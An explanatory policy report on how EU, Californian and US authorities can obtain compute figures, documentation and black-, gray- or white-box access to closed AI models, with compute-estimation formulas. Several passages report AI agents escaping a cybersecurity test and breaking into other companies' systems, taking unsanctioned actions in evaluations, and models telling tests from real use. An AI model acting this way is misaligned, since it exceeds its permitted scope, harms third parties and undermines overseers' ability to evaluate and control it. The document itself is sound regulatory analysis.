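# Compute and data disclosure in AI regulation: what regulators can learn about a model without its weights

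## What a regulator needs to know, and the kinds of access it can have

AI disclosure rules require companies that train large models to tell public authorities, and to some extent the public, how they made a model and what it can do. The European Union, California and New York have all adopted such rules. Authorities need them because they can seldom examine the model itself. The most capable commercial models run on servers controlled by the companies that trained them, and everyone else sends requests and receives answers. To judge such a model, an authority relies on figures for the computing power used to train it, descriptions of the training data, test results, its own questions to the model and, occasionally, limited access to the model's internals.

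### How a model is made, and who keeps the weights

A large language model is a neural network, a program that passes its input through many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that it does better on later examples (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

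Training comes in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, often with images and sound. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. Later training, called post-training, turns it into a product. The developer (the company that trains the model and holds its weights) shows it examples of good answers, rewards it for solving problems, and teaches it to refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. According to the same report, earlier gains in ability came mostly from bigger models and more data, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

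The developer then loads the finished weights onto its servers and offers access through a chat page or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests. The product also has filters that screen requests and answers, usually a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see), and may have tools such as web search. Anyone who queries the product is therefore testing the model and these other parts together. A refusal, for example, may come from the model's training, the system prompt or a filter, and these can look the same to the user.

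Developers have good reasons to keep the weights, since anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who steals the weights gets much of the result without spending that money, and can run the copy without the developer's safeguards, as ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) notes. Nobody can recall weights once others have copies. A developer that hosts its own model can also watch for misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* credits Anthropic's closed system, in part, for the discovery that people had used its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

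Some developers publish their weights anyway. Moonshot, a Chinese company, does so with its Kimi K3 model. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, urged policymakers not to prohibit the practice, partly because they said it increases transparency. A regulator with enough hardware can download an open model's weights and test them itself. Closed models are harder to assess, and their developers also tend to withhold facts about the weights, for commercial reasons. The theft argument is much weaker for such facts, because nobody can run a model just from knowing how many parameters it has.

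### Grading, and the questions behind a grade

Grading here means placing a model in a class of risk or legal duty. The EU's AI Act, for example, has one class for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products, and a stricter class for those "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties for the ordinary class, which are mostly documentation: technical records for the authorities, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training content. Developers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft.

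Under the Act, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model enters the stricter class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes them as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. A model can therefore drop out of the top group without any change to its weights, because other models improve. The recital also notes that the full range of a model's abilities may become clear only after release, so a classification made at launch is provisional.

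Six questions lie behind a grade of this sort, and they call for quite different evidence.

A regulator needs to know the most a model can do, which is hard to measure. If a tester fails to get working instructions for a cyberattack, the model may lack the ability, or the tester may have asked badly. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability by prompting it better, giving it tools, or training it further. The regulator therefore needs test results together with an account of how hard the testers tried, preferably on a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the training to refuse. Even then, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the worst thing an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. Training computation gives a cruder indication of ability, but it is available before anyone has run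 a test.

A regulator needs to know how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do, because a model may be able to deceive its users but rarely do so. Evidence comes from transcripts across many situations, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, and views of the network's internal state. However, testing may itself change the behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

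The third question is how well the safeguards hold. A regulator can learn something by attacking the product as an ordinary user would, and more if it also has the developer's figures on how often the filters miss. Brundage and colleagues observe that these tests need different working conditions from tests of ability. Measuring what a model can do requires lifting the usual limits on the number of queries, but a test of whether the company would notice an attacker who spreads a harmful project over several accounts is valid only if the tester gets no special treatment.

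To judge how well a model is secured against theft, a regulator needs evidence about access controls, staff procedures and outside security reviews, which it cannot get by querying the model. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level three on a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. According to ProtoThema, the rating suggests that the companies could withstand conventional attacks but remained vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays the report and attributes it to two people familiar with the matter, so the public learned of the rating through a leak.

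A regulator also needs to know what data and computation went into the model, and which earlier model, if any, it builds on. Developers hold this information in documents, logs and the data sets themselves. It matters in its own right (for copyright, say) and also hints at the answer to the first question. For example, a model trained on a good deal of virology is a better candidate for certain tests than one whose developer filtered virology out.

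Last, a regulator needs to know how widely people use the model. A small fault in a model with hundreds of millions of users can do more harm than a large one in a model that hardly anyone runs. Some harms barely exist without scale, and Brundage and colleagues give emergent social effects, such as addiction to AI, their own category alongside misuse, unintended behaviour and failures of information security. Customer records and usage logs provide evidence of how widely a model is used, but counting customers misses the developer's own staff. Developers increasingly use highly capable models for AI research inside the company, with little outside oversight. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers also disclose the capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance of these internal models.

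### The list in Annex XIII

Annex XIII of the AI Act lists such information. The Commission uses this list to decide whether to designate models as systemic-risk when they fall below the computation threshold. The Council of the EU's text has seven criteria, (a) to (g).

The first three concern what went into the model: (a) the number of parameters, in practice the number of weights; (b) the quality or size of the data set, measured for example in tokens; and (c) the amount of computation used in training. The annex allows computation to be indicated indirectly, for example by a combination of estimated cost, training time and energy use.

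Criterion (d) covers the model's kinds of input and output, such as text to text or text to image, including special types like biological sequences. It also covers the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each kind. Criterion (e), the broadest, covers benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without additional training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomously it works, how far it scales, and which tools it has.

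The last two criteria are based on the number of users. Under (f), the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Criterion (g) is the number of registered end-users, for which the Act sets no threshold.

None of the seven items on the list requires the weights, but the list leaves out much of what a careful grader would want to know. It touches on how a model tends to behave only through the word "autonomy", and it omits whether safeguards hold and how well the developer protects the model. The Act treats safety testing and security as duties that follow from the grade. That is defensible if the class is meant to capture potential for harm before any precautions, but it means that a well-guarded model and a badly guarded one with the same abilities get the same grade.

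The technical documentation that developers must keep also covers only some of the criteria. Annex XI lists what a developer must document for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. For every general-purpose model, the list includes the number of parameters, the training data, the computation and the energy consumption, so criteria (a) to (c) are well covered. Annex XI requires evaluation results only for models already in the systemic-risk class, and it doesn't mention user numbers. For models below the threshold, which are the ones designation is meant for, the Commission must get its evidence on (e), (f) and (g) from published scores, its own tests or a specific demand to the developer.

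The annex does not rank the criteria either. Recital 111 refers to an overall assessment, so a model might qualify because it has a great many business customers despite its modest size, or because it has alarming test scores despite having few customers. This leaves the Commission a lot of discretion, and it can also revise the list by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give objective, detailed and new reasons.

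### Four kinds of access

How much an outsider can learn about a model depends on the access the developer grants. People who test AI models distinguish black-box, gray-box and white-box access, and count outside-the-box information as a fourth kind.

With black-box access, an evaluator (a person or body outside the developer that tests the model) can send inputs to the model and see its outputs, but not the computation in between.

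Gray-box access adds a limited ability to see or control a model's internals. The most common example is access to token probabilities. To produce text, a language model scores every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token. An ordinary user sees only the token drawn. Suppose a model has a one-in-fifty chance of answering "yes" to a question where it should always answer "no". An evaluator who sees only outputs has to ask hundreds of times to measure that rate, while one who sees the probabilities can read it directly after asking once.

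White-box access is full access to a model's internals. These include the weights, the activations (the numbers the network computes as it turns an input into an output) and the gradients, which measure how the result would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly. Gradients help attackers, and therefore testers, find small changes to a prompt that bring the model closer to breaking its rules, a search that is otherwise largely trial and error.

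An evaluator can do white-box work without taking a copy of the model. Under structured access, the developer's servers run the operations the evaluator chooses and return the results, while the weights stay with the developer. Alternatively, the evaluator can work on the developer's machines at its premises. A regulator without custody of the weights may therefore still have much of the ability to examine them.

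Outside-the-box information concerns how the developer made, tested and deployed the model. Brundage and colleagues treat the other three kinds as cumulative, each including the one before, but this kind is separate, since an evaluator can have many documents and no way to query the model, or the reverse. Their list of sources includes technical papers, logs of computing use, board minutes, interviews with staff, signed statements by management and complaints from users. Nearly all the evidence about security, origins and extent of use is of this kind, and a regulator could not learn how many customers a model has even from full white-box access.

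A regulator usually starts with the least access to a model. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe an external regulator called in after an incident as a typical black-box investigator. They imagine a financial advice firm whose AI assistant, built on another company's model, begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the assistant's document store, malicious instructions hidden in its input, an update to the model, or a weak check on transactions. The model's developer can test directly for poisoned training data, and the firm can compare its logs and prompts. The regulator must infer the cause from the harmful outputs, with less confidence, unless someone with more access cooperates or is legally compelled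 to.

This example also shows how unsettled the terms are. Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify the firm's access as gray-box, although the firm sees only the records of its own deployment and nothing inside the model. Other authors would call that outside-the-box information. The disagreement over fine-tuning matters more. Brundage and colleagues put custom fine-tuning outside the box, along with documents and source code. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions fine-tuning in its short definition of white-box access. Its detailed table, however, lists fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as gray-box, and only fine-tuning with a custom loss function (the formula that determines what training rewards and penalises) as white-box. The two papers also differ on helpful-only versions and the model's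 written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues count both as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues put helpful-only versions outside the box and written reasoning under gray-box.

No deep principle determines how to classify some kinds of access, so this report adopts a convention. Fine-tuning through an interface that the developer runs counts as gray-box access, because the evaluator changes the internals without seeing them. Querying a helpful-only version, or reading the model's written reasoning, counts as black-box access, because the evaluator still only sends inputs and reads text. Logs, prompts and deployment records count as outside-the-box information. When a test depended on one of these extras, naming it is safer than relying on the label.

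### Access, information and time

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not say concretely what that is. To address this problem, Charnock and colleagues published a taxonomy in January 2026 that separates three things the word covers: access to the model, information about the model, and time.

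Access to a model ranges from no access before release to white-box access. Information about it falls into four types: training data, deployment settings, the developer's internal evaluations and its safety measures. For each type, the paper describes minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. Minimal disclosure of internal evaluations may consist only of yes-or-no statements. For example, OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Comprehensive disclosure would mean full reports and transcripts, which can considerably change how dangerous a model appears. A developer that reports only results with the safeguards switched on makes its model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

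Outsiders are most likely to overlook how long evaluators have access. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks, testers can run existing benchmarks and find the obvious weaknesses but usually cannot build new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

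More access in one dimension can sometimes make up for a shortage in another. Token probabilities make results less noisy, so an evaluator with little time can use fewer samples. But a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves, remains very hard to find by querying, even for someone who has the entire training set and the model's specification. And a thousand pages of documents are of little use to a team with four days to read them.

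From these pieces the authors assemble three access levels, each of which includes the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release; versions saved during training; helpful-only version; written reasoning; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; choice of sampling method; token probabilities; filter responses | Full activations, gradients and token scores; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; direct tests of filters |
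| Training data | Topics and sources left out; topics with harmful uses left in; fields covered in later training | Nothing | Detailed breakdown of contents; how the developer selected and filtered them |
| Deployment settings | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Configuration of tools and data connections; sampling settings | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
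| Internal evaluations | Statements about results | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safety measures | List of measures; design and performance of filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds; safety training data; rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | The same | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for releases with a significant jump in capability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the evaluation. They also match the levels to the Code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. This is their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that the Code allows others.

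The short labels can be misleading. The paper describes AL2 as gray-box access with "substantial" information, but on training data AL2 offers nothing beyond AL1, because no leading developer appears to have disclosed more. AL1 is labeled "minimal" information, but its entries on safety measures include filter designs and performance figures that the paper elsewhere classes as substantial. A regulator that wrote "AL2" into a rule would get less information about training data than the label suggests, so it would do better to specify the items it wants.

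A larger worry is that the levels rest mostly on what developers have already chosen to give. AL2 counts as the state of the art because companies have at various times offered fine-tuning, token probabilities and some control over sampling, and because OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government testing institutes details of their filters. AL3 lies beyond it because no outsider had yet tried white-box evaluation of a closed model. This seems a fair description of practice in January 2026, if anything a generous one. Brundage and colleagues found that same month that outside evaluators mostly worked through black-box APIs and rarely if ever saw training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how the developer had trained the model. But the levels are too lenient on developers to serve as a standard for what a regulator should have, since the less developers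 volunteer, the lower the state of the art will be.

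## What the law lets regulators demand

Until August 2026, outsiders could learn little about a closed model without its developer's agreement. That changed in the EU on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models, obtain access to the models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The United States has no comparable federal law. California requires large developers to publish and report certain information without being asked, the Federal Trade Commission uses its general consumer-protection powers, and government institutes test models by agreement with developers.

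### Documents and questions

The EU's powers to demand information increase in stages, starting with Article 53 of the AI Act. Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Act. Because developers must write these documents whether or not anyone asks, regulators should be able to get them quickly. The information is limited, though, and for a model outside the systemic-risk class it need not include evaluation results.

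Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation and any further information needed to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Article 55 contains the extra duties for systemic-risk models. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

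The Commission's questions must relate to compliance, which limits what it can ask. It has an obvious legal basis for asking about testing, incidents or security if the model is in the systemic-risk class, because the developer then has duties on all three. Its basis for asking how well an ordinary model's safeguards hold seems much weaker, even though a small model with poor safeguards could do real harm.

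Legal commentators and journalists disagree about what happens to a developer that doesn't answer a request for information. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, companies have a legal duty to reply, but the Commission must send a second request before it can fine them for silence. The Mondaq commentary says that a developer of a general-purpose model risks a fine for ignoring any request, and that simple requests with no duty to reply belong to a different procedure, for AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. On either account, a false answer is riskier than a late one. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first letters to model developers were titled "Simple request for information", which fits Euractiv's account better.

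Most of the exchange between regulators and developers happens before any formal request. The European Commission calls its informal talks with developers, known as technical compliance dialogues, a "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if the talks are not sufficient. But in March 2026 an AI Office official complained that larger developers were hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026).

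According to Commission guidelines quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), developers that don't sign the Code of Practice, such as Meta, may receive more requests for information and model access than signatories, because the AI Office will understand less about how they comply.

### Access to the model

Under Article 92 the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, but it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office can check whether a developer complies with the Act if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

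Only the first ground, checking compliance, requires the AI Office to request documents before evaluating a model. Under the second, the Office could in principle begin with an evaluation, but only for a model already in the systemic-risk class. If the Commission suspects that a smaller model belongs in that class, it has to frame the evaluation as a compliance check and show that the developer's answers were inadequate. This is awkward because designation is meant for such models.

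Before it requests access, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing, safeguards and other procedures for reducing systemic risk. The request must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusal.

Article 92 says little about how deep the access can go. It mentions APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August. Under its Article 2, access may include:

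- APIs and "internal access", a term the regulation does not define
- source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is in use.

The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, from black-box to full white-box. That is more access than any outside evaluator of a closed model had reported by January 2026, when Charnock and colleagues drew up their access levels. The Commission, at least, is therefore no longer limited to the access developers usually give.

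Some less conspicuous provisions may matter just as much in practice. The Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and volume. Otherwise, a developer could technically comply by offering an interface too slow for a large test. The developer must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. The Commission can have logging of its access switched off to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of its work.

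The rule on logging addresses a problem that had already come up in July 2026, when the Commission was negotiating with Anthropic over how to test its Mythos model. According to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*, one sticking point was how to keep the company from obtaining sensitive information through the tests. A tester who checks whether a model can attack a particular power grid reveals something about that grid with each prompt. Logs would also show the developer which questions to prepare for next time.

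Suppose the AI Office doubts a developer's claim that its model gives no useful help with biological weapons. It could request the evaluation report under Article 91, and then the full transcripts and an account of how hard the testers tried. If it still had doubts, it could ask for API access to a helpful-only version and fine-tune that version to see whether further training brings out the ability. It would need the weights, or the power to run operations on them, only if it wanted to look for the ability inside the network or train the model in ways the developer's interface doesn't support.

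EU law lets regulators demand access to a model's weights, with two qualifications. The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so a developer could object if an API would be enough. The regulation also doesn't mention handing over a copy of the weights, so an inspection on the developer's own servers would seem to satisfy it. A developer might argue in court that weights go beyond what Article 92 allows, since the Act itself names only APIs and source code. That argument looks weak, because the words "further appropriate technical means" are broad and, on an ordinary reading, cover weights as well as code.

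Capacity is a more immediate limit than the law. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that 40 staff work on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider whether they shared owners or staff with the developer, or had contracts with it, over at least the previous 12 months. It is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those are ready, the Commission will usually examine documents first because that takes fewer resources.

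### Corrective measures and fines

If the AI Office finds a problem, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Under Article 101, the Commission can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to refusing access or giving misleading information as to breaking the Act's other rules, so a developer that hides evidence of a violation can still face a large fine.

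Under Regulation 2026/1755, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings, and the developer has at least 21 days to respond in up to 50 pages, not counting evidence. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct. Each request for information or access restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years unless a court case suspends the period.

When there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. To do so, it needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

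### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Both Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, and Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, give that date. The Mondaq commentary's date of 29 August must be wrong, because Euractiv reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, on the weekend of the 29th (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

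One group of requests dealt with safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access developers give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The recipients included some developers of the most advanced models, but Virkkunen didn't name them. She said the Commission had left out some companies it was already in close contact with, so a developer that received no request may have been cooperative.

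The other group of requests, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. According to Euractiv, the Commission wrote to developers that had not published the required training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports a spokesman's figure of more than 30 for all the requests together, so the two groups may overlap. In March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, had already found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI, although small open-source teams had published theirs.

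### Learning about incidents

A regulator can ask only about incidents it knows about. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from "a company blog post".

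Commission officials contradict this. Swissinfo reported that a spokesman confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified the Commission. CNA's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three companies' systems, had both informed them before the incidents became public. The officials had an interest in saying so, but they were better placed than Benifei to know what the AI Office had received.

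Benifei's worry fits a different incident better. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesman confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report. The company said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm an attempt to exploit a security flaw. The Act requires reports of "serious incidents" but leaves unclear how serious an incident must be, so the developer is the first to judge whether to report one. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

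It is also disputed whether the Act applies to accidents during testing. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that specialists doubt the Act covers the July incidents, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also contest its reach. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. One practical argument for the official's reading is that a test that reaches another company's live systems has real-world effects, whatever the developer intended. But a court would have to decide whether an accident counts as testing under real-world conditions.

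In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes these questions and an open letter from several civil society groups, who want the Commission to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about, for example, compute and test results.

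### California's reporting duties

California's SB 53 relies on regular disclosure. As Kodama and Chen explain, it applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Stricter duties apply to "large" developers, which had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

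A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with third parties and secures its weights. It must then follow the framework or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This makes the company's own safety policy legally binding, but it also gives the company a reason to promise little, because a vague commitment is hard to break. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires more detailed frameworks.

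Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law's list of critical safety incidents includes a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls, except in a test designed to provoke deception. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines by the type of harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to health, rights, property or the environment. A serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights, must be reported within five days.

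Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. This gives the state some information about models that the public cannot use. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers or violations, which can help the state learn about incidents a company decides not to report. But none of the duties that Kodama and Chen describe gives the state access to a model, so California cannot check a developer's test results by repeating the tests.

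### Federal demands and proposals

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices but has no special powers over AI models. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

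The FTC's demands can produce internal emails and sworn statements, which may reveal more about a developer's conduct than any disclosure form. They are best suited to showing that a company told its customers one thing and did another. If a company published nothing about a risk, the FTC would have less to compare with the company's records. The agency also has no routine way to find out what a new model can do before release.

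In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major AI proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so withholding information would presumably delay the release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see how staff test and use a model day by day. Even the EU's access rules do not clearly provide for this. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

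### Testing by agreement

Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested closed models without a law that compels developers to cooperate. They can get access that ordinary customers do not have. Wright reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran cyber evaluations on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its built-in filters for cyber-related activity switched off. In the same series of tests, which also covered Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, so the institute learned how the models behave as well as what they can do.

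Agreements have an advantage over formal demands because a developer that expects help from the testers has a reason to explain its model to them. The EU has used agreements too. Anthropic let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, examine Mythos while the Commission was still negotiating its own terms. But a developer can decline, delay or narrow the access, and it is most likely to do so when it expects bad results. An institute that relies on agreements cannot fine the developer, and it may hesitate to publish criticism because it could lose access to the next model.

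The table sets out these powers as they stood in early December 2026.

| Who asks | What they can ask for | Depth | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, Article 53 | Technical documentation | Outside-the-box | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| European Commission, Article 91 | Documentation and further information on compliance | Outside-the-box | The same maximum, including for misleading answers |
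| European Commission, Article 92 and Regulation 2026/1755 | Access for evaluation | Black-box to white-box, including weights and hosting infrastructure | The same maximum for failure to give access |
| California, SB 53 | Published framework, incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk | Outside-the-box | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
| FTC | Documents and testimony about possible unfair or deceptive practices | Outside-the-box | A court can order compliance |
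| Proposed federal regulator (not law) | Evaluations; under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators inside companies | Depends on the final text | Power to block dangerous models |
| UK and US government institutes | Whatever the developer agrees to | Has included testing with filters off | None |

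## How training compute is counted and reported

Developers of general-purpose AI models must document each model's training compute for the EU's AI Office, unless the model is released under a qualifying free and open-source licence and is not classed as posing systemic risk. The same figure shows whether a model has passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. No instrument measures training compute directly, so developers estimate it using methods set out in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

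### The two formulas

The hardware-based method works from the chips and how long they ran:

C = N × L × H × U

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips.
- L is the time they ran, in seconds.
- H is the peak theoretical performance of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- U is the average utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieved.

If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

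The architecture-based method works from the model and its data. For a large language model that uses all its weights on every token, the Commission gives a short approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model trained on, including repeats. In one of the Commission's examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

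*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains the factor of 6 by counting the operations in a training step. In the forward pass, the network makes a prediction. The chip multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations per weight. In the backward pass, the training algorithm works out how to correct the weights. This takes two more multiply-and-add steps per weight, one to find how the error depends on that weight and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore takes four operations per weight, for a total of six per weight per token. Generating text with a finished model needs only the forward pass, so it takes about two operations per weight per token.

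Suppose a developer runs 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak of 989 TFLOP/s (9.89 × 10^14 operations per second), and utilisation is 40%:

C = 10,000 × 5,184,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP

The chips train a model with 200 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) = 2.04 × 10^25 FLOP

Real cases are less tidy. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found an average difference of about 1.4 times.

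### Where the formulas mislead

Utilisation is the easiest number to get wrong in the hardware formula. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. With the same chips and 60 days, 20% gives 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP and 60% gives 3.1 × 10^25. The developer has to measure how much useful arithmetic the chips did, because the "utilisation" that monitoring software displays is often the share of time a chip was busy, which can be close to 100%.

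To save memory, developers also often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. The Commission excludes this repeated work. If a developer repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per weight and token instead of six, so a total taken straight from the hardware would be a third too high.

Chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the developer must use the peak figure for the number format it trained in. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

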